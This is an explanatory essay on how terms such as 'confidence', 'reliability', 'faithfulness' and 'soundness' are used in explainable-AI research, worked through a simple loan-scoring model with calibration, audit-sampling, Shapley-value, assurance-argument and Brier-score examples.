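# Confidence, reliability and soundness in explainable AI: what the words mean and how to choose among them

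## The words used to judge explanations of AI systems

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of AI research that studies how to show people why an AI system produced its output. Clinciu and Hastie (2019), in *A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology*, trace the word "explainable" back to the mid-1970s and attribute the field's recent prominence to deep learning, which produces models that people cannot understand just by reading them. Researchers, auditors and regulators now have to judge explanations as well as produce them, using words such as "reliable", "sound", "faithful" and "confident".

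A writer who says "the explanation is reliable" may be describing something other than the explanation. They may mean that the prediction was right, that the model performs well, that the software that produces the explanation gives consistent results, or only that the staff trust what they see on the screen. The first step in reading any such claim is to ask what its key word describes.

### Models, explanations and a loan

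A model is a program that takes data about a case and returns a prediction. In machine learning, a computer fits the model to past cases, so there may be no human author who can explain why it works as it does. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) write the model as f, the case as x, the prediction as f(x) and the explaining method as e. The method produces a local explanation, e(f(x)), when applied to a single prediction, and a global explanation, e(f), when applied to the model as a whole. This notation distinguishes the model, its prediction, the method and the explanation, which people often confuse in ordinary prose.

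The running example is a loan model simple enough to check by hand. It looks at four yes-or-no facts about an applicant. A and B are two indicators of debt, C is a recent missed payment, and D is the channel through which the application arrived. The predicted risk of default is

risk = 0.6 (if A or B is present) + 0.3 (if C is present).

Having both debt indicators adds no more to the risk score than having one, and D has no effect on the score. The model denies the loan when the score is 0.5 or above. One applicant has A, B and C, so the score is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 and the model denies the loan. The rule determines the score, but not how often such applicants actually default. Unlike in most real models, all the workings are visible, so anyone can compare an explanation of the denial with what the model does.

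An explanation is an account of why a model produced an output. Two kinds matter most for this example. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its influence on the output, so the applicant would receive one number each for A, B, C and D. Two popular attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, work by altering parts of the input and observing how the prediction changes. A rationale names a set of features as the reasons, for instance "A and C", without numbers. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that feature-based explanation has no agreed formal definition, and the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed reported 16 techniques for it.

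An explanation is also distinct from the understanding that somebody gains from it. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) describes an analyst who reads evidence about a system and gives an account of it, and a recipient who then reads that account through their own assumptions. Zhong's opening example is a rejected loan applicant. To find out whether such an applicant understands the decision, one has to observe or ask them, because no property of the text they received settles it.

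An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true in a stated setting. The bank in the example might claim that its denial letters give applicants the true reasons for the model's decisions. Its assurance case would give the reasons to believe this claim, including evidence from tests of the explanations.

### Seven things a quality word can describe

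With these pieces in place, "reliable" can attach to at least seven different things in the loan example, and each invites its own question.

| What "reliable" describes | In the loan example | What a reader would ask |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction | The score of 0.9 for this applicant | Is this score good enough to act on? |
| A model | The scoring rule, across all applicants | Does it keep working in use? |
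| An explanation | "The model denied the loan because of A and C" | Is that true of the model? |
| An explaining method | The software that produced the explanation | How does it do on other applicants, or on a second run? |
| A test | The bank's procedure for grading explanations | Would a repeat give the same grade? |
| An argument | The bank's case for sending these letters out | Does the evidence support the conclusion? |
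| A person's attitude | A loan officer's readiness to act on the explanation | Does the officer rely on it, and is that wise? |

A good answer in one row does not imply a good answer in any other. The officer may rely every day on an explanation that is false of the model, or an explanation may be true of a model that predicts defaults badly. Nauta and colleagues stress this last case in their review of how researchers evaluate explanations, noting that when an explanation looks unreasonable, the fault may lie with the model or with the explaining method, and that a person who sees only the explanation cannot tell which. For example, a letter that blamed the application channel would look odd to any loan officer. It would be false of the model above, which ignores D, but accurate for a badly trained model that did use the channel.

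Careful writers also use the same word in senses that belong to different rows. Within a single paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues write of reliable models, unreliable XAI approaches, reliable workflows and reliable representations of model behaviour. None of these uses is wrong, and the context usually makes the meaning clear. That meaning can be lost when someone copies the adjective into a summary or a compliance form without its context. The attitude row has the longest history. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) dates the use of "rely" in the sense of depending on or trusting someone to the 1570s. Its definition of "reliable" for machine learning, consistently good and worthy of trust, combines a claim about performance with a claim about what people should feel.

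### One word with two meanings, two words with one

Two different kinds of confusion are at work in this vocabulary, and they call for different habits of reading.

"Confidence" has more than one meaning in XAI. Nauta and colleagues include it among twelve properties of a good explanation and find two senses of it in the literature: how certain the model is of its prediction, and how likely it is that the explanation is true. Suppose the bank's screen shows "confidence 90%" beside the reasons for the denial. The figure could be the model's score of 0.9, or somebody's estimate of how likely it is that the stated reasons are the real ones. The two numbers could differ widely, and nothing on the screen would show it.

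Professions also use the same word differently. Graziani and colleagues report that EU legislation uses "transparent" to mean giving people meaningful information about a system's underlying logic, whereas developers tend to mean that someone can take the system apart and simulate its steps. They compare this to two people discussing a car, one thinking about pistons and the other about how to start, steer and stop it.

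At other times several words share one meaning. Nauta and colleagues group "truthfulness" and "faithfulness" under "correctness", which is how well an explanation matches the model it explains. Other authors call this "fidelity". A reader who thinks these words name different properties will credit an explanation with several merits when it has one. But Graziani and colleagues give "fidelity" and "faithfulness" separate formulas, one based on how often a simple stand-in model agrees with the original and the other on a correlation between importance scores. So when two words look interchangeable, it is safer to check what each author measured.

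This is partly because the words are borrowed from other fields. "Soundness" comes from logic and "confidence", in its technical sense, from statistics, while "reliability" has separate histories in engineering and psychological testing. People in those fields still use the original definitions, and some of them now sit on review panels with machine-learning researchers. Even "interpretable" has an earlier formal meaning, though few people who call a neural network interpretable have it in mind. As Graziani and colleagues note, in mathematical logic one theory is interpretable in another if a translation exists that preserves the validity of its theorems.

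### How unsettled the usage is

The best-studied quarrel concerns the field's own name. Some authors separate explainability from interpretability and some do not, and those who separate them disagree about how. Zhong finds three positions:

- Interpretability comes first. A model whose mechanism people can follow is able to explain its outputs by default.
- Explainability implies interpretability, but some interpretable models still fail to yield valid explanations.
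- The words mean the same.

Zhong chose the literature by hand and says that it cannot support claims about how common each position is.

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 specialists in explaining language-processing systems, held between December 2023 and September 2024. Of the 94 specialists contacted, 14 expressed interest, and a referral added one more. Interviewees defined "explainability" and "interpretability" and said whether the two differ. Seven of the 15 treated the terms as interchangeable. Ten described explainability as accounting for a model's output, whatever goes on inside, and ten described interpretability as understanding the model itself, including its internals. Only eight people kept the words apart, so at least two of those who called them interchangeable must also have given the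 output-centred definition of explainability, which shows that people can have a distinction in mind without marking it in the words they use.

Most interviewees wanted common definitions, though Dhaini and colleagues give no exact count. Perhaps surprisingly, the industry practitioners used simpler and more consistent terminology than the academics. The sample is small and came largely through existing contacts and referrals. The study covers only language processing, and all the interviews were in English. The paper is also inconsistent about who took part, giving ten people from industry and five from academia in one place and nine and six in another. Dhaini and colleagues warn against generalizing from their percentages. Seven out of 15 is poor evidence of how the whole field divides, though it is good evidence that experienced people disagree.

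In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) tallied the keywords in definitions of "explanation", "explainability" and "XAI". They took the definitions from 100 peer-reviewed articles that reported studies with real users, which they found by searching eight databases, most recently in January 2024. Definitions of all three terms often use "system", "decision", "model", "understand" and "user", but their other keywords differ. Definitions of "explanation" often use content words such as "reason", "feature" and "justification", while definitions of "XAI" include "transparency" and "trust". "Interpretable" appears in definitions of both "XAI" and "explainability", so some authors define one disputed term using another.

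Word counts are limited evidence, because two definitions can share "model" and "understand" and still disagree about whether an explanation has to be true. Many of the counts are also only two or three, and the articles come from research on interactive systems such as recommenders. Still, "accuracy" appears twice among the leading keywords, and "faithful", "reliable" and "sound" do not appear at all. This suggests that authors, at least in this area of research, define an explanation mainly by what it offers the user and do not state whether it must be true to the model.

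Earlier attempts show that this vocabulary is hard to clarify. In a 2019 workshop paper, Clinciu and Hastie compared dictionary entries for "transparency", "intelligibility", "interpretability" and "explainability" with quotations from researchers. The dictionaries were little help, since Oxford's entry for "interpret" includes "to explain" and its entry for "explain" includes making something intelligible. They selected their papers by hand and did not count how often each usage occurred, so their survey shows that usage varies but not by how much. They concluded that interpreting a model and explaining its behaviour are fundamentally different activities, and urged the field to be wary of using the words interchangeably.

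Graziani and colleagues invited 18 experts to an online round table in April 2021 and used it to build a taxonomy covering eight fields, including law, sociology, cognitive psychology and healthcare research. Their shared definition calls an AI system interpretable if one can translate its workings and outcomes into language people understand without affecting the system's validity. They still needed field-specific entries, such as a sociological one that defines interpretability as a relationship of trust between human and machine. The experts attended by invitation, and several belonged to the project that sponsored the event. A round table also cannot show how often people use a word in a given sense. Graziani and colleagues say they did not want to impose one taxonomy over others.

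Their literature review lists Clinciu and Hastie among the authors who equate "interpretable" with "explainable", although those two had warned against doing so. In one passage it places Zachary Lipton, who wrote an influential 2016 essay on interpretability, among those who use the words interchangeably, and in another among those who clearly distinguish them. If specialists in terminology have trouble classifying their colleagues' usage, a lawyer or safety engineer should not expect to infer a definition from an author's name or field.

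Loose terms can be useful, but they work much less well for comparing results. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) uses Marvin Minsky's phrase "suitcase words" for terms that hold many meanings, such as interpretability, and accepts that they can serve well in common speech or as aspirations. Nauta and colleagues deliberately treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as equivalent so that they don't miss relevant papers that use the other word, which is sensible for a literature search. According to *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026), the lack of agreed terms has made it hard to carry XAI findings from one study to another, because researchers differed over what counts as an action or what information belongs in an explanation.

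*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) still describes the use of interpretability, explainability and transparency as inconsistent. The broadest recent count, by Moshkovitz and colleagues, covers 617 XAI papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve, while 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. At least 45% of the papers therefore claimed to test an explanation's faithfulness without formally stating its purpose. A language model coded the papers by answering 20 yes-or-no questions about each one. The researchers checked just 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. That is about one check per question, which is too few to confirm any single percentage, but the gap between 11% and 56% is wide enough that a fair amount of miscoding would not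 close it.

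## Reading a claim about confidence

The "confidence 90%" on the loan officer's screen could refer to the model's prediction or to the reasons given for it. It might also be the result of a statistical test, a safety assessor's judgement, or a record of how sure the officer feels. Each of these needs a different check, and a figure that passes one can fail the others.

### Model confidence and calibration

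Model confidence is the probability or score a model assigns to its output. In a neural network, it usually comes from the softmax, a final step that turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. These numbers look like probabilities, but the softmax does not ensure that they match how often the network is right. *Confident AI* (Davis, 2022) cites a press report that a US Air Force model for classifying targets was right 25% of the time and 90% confident.

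Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Weather forecasters have long checked it by counting how often it rained on the days they gave a 70% chance of rain. The bank can do the same with defaults. If 100 applicants scored 0.9 and 70 of them defaulted, the model is overconfident by 0.2 for that group. A single applicant's outcome can't show whether the model is calibrated, because even when a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, about ten applicants in a hundred repay.

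Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses such checks into one number. The analyst sorts N predictions into groups, finds the gap between the average score and the observed rate in each group, and weights each gap by the group's share of the cases:

ECE = sum over groups of (cases in group / N) × |average score − observed rate|

The loan model can produce only four scores, so the groups form themselves. Suppose the bank has these records for 1,000 past applicants:

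| Score | Applicants | Defaults | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 90 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.06. This average is fairly low even though the gap is 0.2 among the applicants with the highest scores, all of whom the bank would now turn down. A useless model can also have a perfect ECE. In these records 280 of the 1,000 applicants defaulted, so a model that gave everybody a score of 0.28 would have an ECE of zero but could not tell one applicant from another.

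Engineers can often correct poor calibration after training. The most popular method, according to Davis, is temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant before the softmax. This makes the probabilities less or more extreme without changing which answer ranks first. But one constant may not suit every group. If the bank converted its scores to log-odds and divided them by about 2.6 to turn 0.9 into 0.7, it would also turn 0.3 into 0.42, making the scores wrong for the one group where they had been right. Davis recommends a separate constant for each class for a similar reason.

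A system's confidence can also be higher because its claim is less specific. In an example from Davis, a classifier looking at one picture of a vehicle is 61% confident that it is a Toyota sedan, 84% that it is a sedan and 98% that it is a car. A reader who sees "98% confident" therefore still has to find out which claim the figure refers to.

Language models complicate this further because their output can include statements of confidence. When a model outputs "I am 90% sure", that percentage is part of the generated text and may differ from the probability the model assigned to its answer. As with the loan scores, the reader can test it by collecting the answers that came with "90%" and counting how many were right. To test a phrase such as "fairly sure", the reader first has to translate it into a number, and people will disagree about which number. If the output also includes reasons,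 the reader cannot tell whether the 90% applies to the answer alone or to the reasons as well.

### Statistical confidence

Statistical confidence describes a procedure, a meaning the statistician Jerzy Neyman gave it in the 1930s. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that, over many repetitions, produces intervals containing the true value at least 95% of the time.

Suppose the bank wants to claim that fewer than one denial letter in 1,000 misstates the model's reasons. An auditor draws letters at random, compares each with the scoring rule and finds no errors. How many letters does the auditor need to check? If the true probability of a wrong letter is p, one letter passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent letters all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants a clean result to be unlikely if the failure probability is as high as p, and sets the limit at 5%:

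(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001 the right-hand side is 2,994.2, which the auditor rounds up to 2,995 letters. Dividing 3 by p gives 3,000, which is close enough for a mental check. An auditor who decided beforehand to tolerate one wrong letter would need about 4,740 letters.

Working out the probability that the bank's claim is true requires knowing, or assuming, how probable it was before the audit, so a pass at 95% confidence does not make the claim 95% likely to be true. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 banks that each run the audit, 980 get exactly one letter in 1,000 wrong, so the claim is false for them, and the other 20 get every letter right. About 49 of the 980 will pass by luck, along with all 20 flawless banks. The claim is therefore true at 20 of the 69 banks that pass, or 29%. If half of the 1,000 banks had been flawless, the figure would have been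 about 95%, with the same audit and the same statistical confidence.

The calculation also assumes that the letters are drawn independently from the population the claim is about, and that the auditor can recognise a wrong one. It would give the same result even if the auditor took all 2,995 letters from one branch.

Comparisons between models raise a similar problem. Davis describes a hypothetical classifier whose average accuracy is 85%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point between training runs. Random differences at the start of training could then give a single run an accuracy anywhere from about 82% to 88%. Davis's group trained 15 networks of each kind and compared them with a significance test. He adds that a statistically significant difference may still be too small to matter in practice.

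### Confidence in an explanation

Nauta and colleagues found both senses of "confidence" in the literature on explanations. They class it as a matter of presentation, which covers whether the explanation comes with probability information and whether that information is accurate. When the figure is the model's certainty, the bank can check it for calibration. A figure for the explanation itself is more contentious. Some researchers doubt that showing people such probabilities helps, because people have trouble judging them.

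Other lists of properties treat confidence differently. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) lists the certainty of the model and the certainty of the explaining method as separate properties, and calls both complicated. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations without human subjects and listed seven desirable qualities, none of which is confidence. An explanation can therefore do well on a published list of quality measures that doesn't cover how certain the model or the explaining method is.

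A newer kind of explanation, the uncertainty attribution, scores each feature by its influence on how uncertain the model is. For a loan applicant, it might highlight a combination of debts that was rare in the training data. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) adapts the twelve properties to such attributions and finds that they do not carry over easily, because Nauta and colleagues wrote them for explanations of predictions. So "an explanation with uncertainty" could mean one that reports the model's uncertainty, one that explains it, or one that is itself uncertain.

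We can sometimes put an interval around an explanation that is itself in doubt. The attribution method SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. For the loan, the calculation starts with an applicant who has none of the four facts and adds A, B, C and D one at a time in some order. It credits each fact with the rise in the score when that fact is added, then averages over all possible orders. Whichever of A and B comes first gets 0.6 and the other gets nothing, so each averages 0.3. C always gets 0.3 and D always gets 0. The four averages add up to the score of 0.9.

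Software can try all 24 orders of four features, but forty features have far too many orders, so it has to estimate the averages, for example from a random sample of orders. Suppose it samples 100 orders for the loan. In each one, A gets either 0.6 or 0 with equal chances, so the standard deviation is 0.3 and the standard error is 0.3/√100 = 0.03. A 95% interval around an estimate of 0.3 runs from roughly 0.24 to 0.36. With 10,000 orders, it narrows to between 0.294 and 0.306.

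This interval covers only the error from sampling orders, not the effect of the choice of starting point. If the software starts from an applicant who already has B, adding A never changes the score, so A's attribution is exactly 0, far outside both intervals. Both starting points are valid, but for different questions about the applicant. A reader could easily conclude from a narrow interval around 0.3 that A's influence is a settled fact about the model, when the interval shows only that the software has sampled enough orders.

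### Assurance confidence

Safety engineers use "confidence" to mean how strongly the evidence and argument justify believing a claim. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk. A statistical result can be part of those grounds, but somebody still has to judge whether it is relevant to the claim.

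Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, explain how a team can have one kind of confidence without the other. They borrow a scale with four levels of uncertainty. The first two cover randomness in the world and the probabilities and confidence intervals that describe it. The third is about whether the evidence is complete, and the fourth is about whether anyone understands the situation well enough to know what evidence would be relevant. A team may measure a model's robustness with a known confidence interval, which deals with the lower levels, and still be unable to show that the measurements relate to the safety claim or that the test inputs resemble those in use. In one of their examples, the designers of a pedestrian detection system cannot fully specify what counts as a pedestrian. More test images would narrow the interval without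 solving that problem, and Burton and Herd suggest requiring the system to detect every obstacle instead, human or not.

Researchers have tried to quantify confidence in assurance arguments since the 1990s. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve such techniques for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, which link claims through conditional probabilities, six used theories that separate disbelief from lack of evidence, and one used weighted averages. For each technique, they tried to reproduce the inventors' own worked example, then altered it to see whether the answer remained sensible. They found counterexamples for nine. The other three could not be fully tested, because two came without an example they could replicate and the third had an example that was unsuitable for altering.

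Six of the nine techniques allowed good evidence for some claims to hide bad evidence for others. In one altered example, a system had 21 hazards. When the evidence on every hazard was favourable, the technique's rating of the support for "all hazards dealt with" was 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then changed the evidence on a single hazard to point strongly to failure, and the rating fell only to 0.765, which still counted as acceptable. Next they merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and the rating dropped to 0.079. How finely an analyst divides up hazards is largely a matter of taste, so it should not decide whether a system goes into service.

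Another technique calculated 89.5% confidence that a system was safe, given 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete. Graydon and Holloway reduced the confidence in the list to 0.1%, and the result was still 86.4%. A third technique could not distinguish two systems whose risks differed by a factor of 100,000, because it assessed the frequency of failures separately from their severity.

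Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody had shown these numbers to be a suitable basis for putting a critical system into service. A counterexample proves that a technique can go wrong, but not how often, and they accept that a flawed technique might still do better on average than the alternatives. To find out, they wanted studies of whether different analysts get similar results, whether those results survive harmless changes in the argument, and whether the results predict accidents.

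The most direct reply came from Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. For them confidence in a claim is a subjective probability that it is true, and assessors should calculate it only after they have judged the argument logically sound and dealt with the objections to it. An argument with one badly supported hazard would fail at that earlier stage and never reach the calculation. In the example of the incomplete hazard list, their method multiplies the 90% confidence in the rest of the argument by the confidence in the list. That gives 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and practically nothing when it is close to zero. (They misquote the low figure as 0.01%, but the corrected result, 0.09%, makes the same point.)

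They also gave up a method of their own, which multiplied the confidence in all the supporting claims. Ten independent claims at 95% each gave 0.95^10, or about 60%. A more cautious version, for claims that may be related, added up the doubts instead, so ten doubts of 5% left 50% confidence. They no longer recommend either method for general use because both give very low confidence in any large argument, whatever its merits. The new method starts from how the supporting claims relate to one another, for instance whether they divide the problem between them or address the same problem in different ways.

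This is a good answer to the counterexamples, but it relies more heavily on the people who judge whether an argument is sound. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their calculation, like most, is not very sensitive to one weak claim among many. If assessors wrongly accept such a claim and give it high confidence, the calculation will not reveal the mistake. They call the example of the merged hazards contrived and argue that smaller claims would normally carry less confidence, but that adjustment also depends on judgement. In a later version with the same title, Bloomfield and Rushby (2026) keep logical and adversarial review as the main criteria and offer the calculation as an additional tool.

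Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, take another route and keep doubt in the calculation throughout. They divide an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. With r pieces of evidence for the claim, s against it, and a constant W, usually 2:

belief = r/(r + s + W), disbelief = s/(r + s + W), uncertainty = W/(r + s + W)

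Suppose the bank checks 18 letters and finds all of them right. Belief is 18/20 = 0.9, disbelief is 0 and uncertainty is 0.1. A second bank checks 98 letters and finds 90 right and 8 wrong. Belief is again 0.9, but disbelief is 0.08 and uncertainty only 0.02. The first bank needs to check more letters, while the second needs to find out what went wrong. "90% confidence" alone would not have shown this difference. Herd and colleagues also attach an opinion to each step of reasoning, so anyone who lets strong evidence make up for a weak inference has to justify it. But they demonstrate the approach on only one worked example, and Graydon and Holloway had found that a plausible worked example was not enough. Several of the techniques that failed in 2016 divided opinion into the same three parts.

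### The confidence people feel

Davis distinguishes a system's internal confidence from the external confidence of the person using it, and hopes that calibrating internal confidence will help build external confidence. External confidence can also grow for other reasons. Dembinsky and colleagues cite a 2021 study by van der Waa and others as finding that people trust predictions more readily when given an explanation, often without examining it carefully.

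Specialists can also trust a technique without evidence that it is accurate. One of the twelve techniques in the NASA review was supported by a survey of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation about it. Thirteen agreed, four of them strongly, that it would lead to more accurate assessments of safety evidence, and the other eight neither agreed nor disagreed. As Graydon and Holloway point out, the experts had no data on its accuracy, and people who have just sat through a presentation may want to be helpful. The technique grades a list of hazards according to whether a different person checked it, whether the staff attended the workshops and whether there is information on their competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers with a long and well-documented record of incompetence who worked independently and attended every workshop. Their work could fully meet every criterion,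 and the technique would then assign it very high confidence.

An experimenter has to record both confidence and accuracy, because a satisfaction survey alone would count higher confidence as a success even if accuracy had not improved. Suppose the bank gives two similar groups of loan officers the same 100 past applications, and only one group sees explanations. Both groups predict the outcome correctly 65% of the time, but average stated confidence is 66% without explanations and 80% with them. The explanations have then made the officers less well calibrated, even if every explanation described the model accurately.

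### Telling the senses apart

A possible remedy is to separate "likelihood" from "confidence", as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, does. Its likelihood terms stand for ranges of probability, so "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Its five grades of confidence, from very low to very high, depend on how good and how consistent the evidence is. The bank could write, "A denial letter is very likely (at least 90%) to give the model's true reasons. We hold this with medium confidence, because we checked letters from only one month." Readers would then know the weakness in the evidence, which they couldn't learn from a single percentage.

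The convention works only for readers who know it. A statistician may still take "medium confidence" to imply a confidence interval. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, with serious consequences. Printing the numerical range beside the word, as in the bank's sentence, avoids that misunderstanding, but the writer still has to say whether the probability is about the prediction or the explanation.

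A reader can work out the intended meaning of a claim such as "90% confidence" by asking what would show the figure to be wrong.

| If the 90% refers to | Ask |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction | Of past cases with this score, how many turned out as predicted? |
| A statistical procedure | What did the testers sample, and does it resemble the cases in use? |
| The explanation | Does the figure cover the stated reasons, and which sources of error does it leave out? |
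| A claim in an assurance case | Who made the judgement, and what evidence would lower it? |
| A person's feeling | Are people who feel this sure right more often? |

If nobody can answer any of these questions, the bank should take the number off the screen. If the number is the model's score, a better label would be "predicted risk of default: 90%; of past applicants with this score, 70% defaulted". The officer would then know what the number is and how far to trust it, but would still need to ask separately whether A and C were the real reasons.

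## Reading a claim about reliability

Suppose the loan officer asks whether A and C were the real reasons for the denial, and the vendor replies that its explanation software is reliable. An engineer would take this to mean that the software rarely fails, while a psychologist would take it to mean that a second run would give the same result. A forecaster would take it to mean that stated probabilities match events well, and a philosopher would take it to mean that the software usually leads people to true beliefs. All four senses are well established, and the vendor's claim could be true in only one of them.

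### Engineering reliability

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this definition assumes people have agreed on what counts as a failure, know what demands the system will face (its operational profile), and have set limits on the conditions in which the probability holds.

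The period matters more than people expect. If the server that writes the bank's explanations fails at a constant rate, once per 1,000 hours on average, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is

R(t) = e^(−t/1000)

A server can be 98% reliable over one day and 49% reliable over thirty days, so neither figure means much without its period.

The definition of failure can matter even more. A server might never crash but wrongly give the application channel, D, as the reason in every letter. It is perfectly reliable if a failure is a letter that doesn't go out, but its reliability is zero from the first letter onwards if a failure is a letter with a false reason. A vendor could truthfully quote the first figure to a bank worried about false reasons, but the bank couldn't use it to judge whether the reasons in its letters are true.

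Engineers treat reliability as one part of dependability, a broader idea that Jean-Claude Laprie and later Algirdas Avizienis and others formalized. The other parts include availability, safety, integrity and maintainability. Availability is the one people most often mistake for reliability. A server that drops out for one second every hour is available 99.97% of the time but never runs for a full hour without failing. An applicant waiting for a letter wouldn't notice, but a job that needs an uninterrupted hour would never finish.

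### Measurement reliability

Psychologists call a test reliable if it gives consistent results when someone repeats it, or when the raters or the questions change. Validity is a separate property, which is whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure.

The bank could easily build a test that is reliable but not valid. If its clerks passed every letter that mentions a debt indicator, any two clerks would agree on every letter, today and next year. But they would also pass a letter that blames B when the applicant doesn't have B.

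In the standard theory, a score is the sum of a true score and a random error, and reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

"True score" is a misleading name, because it means the average over many repetitions, which can be consistently wrong. The formula also makes reliability depend on how much the true scores vary. If the bank grades a mixed batch of letters whose true scores have a variance of 9, and the error variance is 1, the reliability is 0.9. If it then grades a batch of very similar letters whose true scores have a variance of 1, the same test with the same error variance has a reliability of 0.5. A reliability figure from a published study may therefore not apply to the bank's own letters.

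Raw agreement between raters can also mislead. Suppose two clerks each pass 90 letters out of 100. Both pass the same 82 and fail the same 2, so they agree on 84. But two clerks who each passed 90% of letters at random would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. The bank wanted the clerks to identify bad letters, but they hardly agree on which letters are bad.

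Richard Tomsett and colleagues brought these ideas to XAI in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020). A saliency map highlights the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier, and researchers have proposed several metrics for scoring how faithful such maps are. Tomsett's group tested these metrics as a psychologist would test a questionnaire. They treated the test images as raters and checked whether a metric ranked the saliency methods in the same order from one image to the next. They also checked whether metrics that supposedly measure the same property agreed with each other.

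"Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics" (Tomsett et al., 2020) found that metrics for the faithfulness of saliency maps could be statistically unreliable and inconsistent, and that small changes in how they were calculated could noticeably change the result. A ranking of explanation methods may therefore depend on which images or metric the researchers chose. A good or bad score on such a metric is weak evidence of whether a saliency map is faithful, though the finding doesn't show that the maps were unfaithful. Anyone who reports a faithfulness score should also report how repeatable it is.

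### Reliability in forecasting

Forecasters use "reliability" for a quantity that is better when it is lower. It is part of the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast probability and what happened, with 1 for an event and 0 for no event. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that one can split this score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

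Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency, so a higher value means worse calibration. Resolution measures how far the event rates among cases given different forecasts differ from the overall event rate. Uncertainty depends only on that overall rate, which the forecaster can't control.

Suppose a forecaster gives 100 cases a probability of 0.9, and 70 of the events happen. Another 100 cases get 0.2, and 20 happen. Overall, 90 of the 200 events happen, a rate of 0.45. Then

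reliability = ½ × (0.9 − 0.7)² + ½ × (0.2 − 0.2)² = 0.02

resolution = ½ × (0.7 − 0.45)² + ½ × (0.2 − 0.45)² = 0.0625

uncertainty = 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475

Brier score = 0.02 − 0.0625 + 0.2475 = 0.205

If the forecaster had given 0.7 to the first group, reliability would have fallen to 0 and the Brier score to 0.185. A forecaster who gave all 200 cases a probability of 0.45 would also have a reliability of 0, just as a model that gave every applicant the same score could have an ECE of zero. But that forecaster's resolution would also be 0, and their Brier score would be 0.2475, worse than the overconfident forecaster's.

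People from different fields who share a report can misread the direction of the scale. In forecasting, a lower reliability score is better, so "reliability: 0.02" is a decent result, but a safety engineer who saw it would probably stop the project. Some researchers avoid the problem by reversing the scale. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the Brier score from 1 and call the result predictability. Higher is then better, and the forecasts above would score 0.795.

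### Reliable processes in philosophy

In philosophy, reliability is central to a theory of justified belief. Alvin Goldman argued in 1979 that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs, such as good eyesight in daylight, as opposed to wishful thinking. Nobody has to understand how the process works, which makes the theory attractive for computers whose calculations are too long for anyone to follow. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied it to computer simulations in 2018 under the name computational reliabilism. They argued that evidence such as successful testing, a good track record and expert judgement can give scientists good reason to believe the results of an opaque simulation.

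On this view, the loan officer could be justified in believing that A and C were the reasons without seeing the scoring rule, if the explanation software usually gives true reasons. Reliability in this sense depends on truth, unlike the reliability of a psychologist's test.

A well-known objection to Goldman's theory, called the generality problem, is that any belief comes from many processes at once, and they may not be equally reliable. Suppose the software explains 1,000 denials. It is right 99% of the time for 900 of them, but only 60% of the time for the 100 applicants who have both debt indicators. Overall it is right in 951 cases, or about 95%. The applicant in the running example has both indicators, so their letter could be described as the product of a process that is 95% reliable or of one that is 60% reliable, and Goldman's theory doesn't settle which. The figure for the narrower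 group is plainly more useful to the bank, which should report reliability separately for any group of applicants where it has reason to expect a difference.

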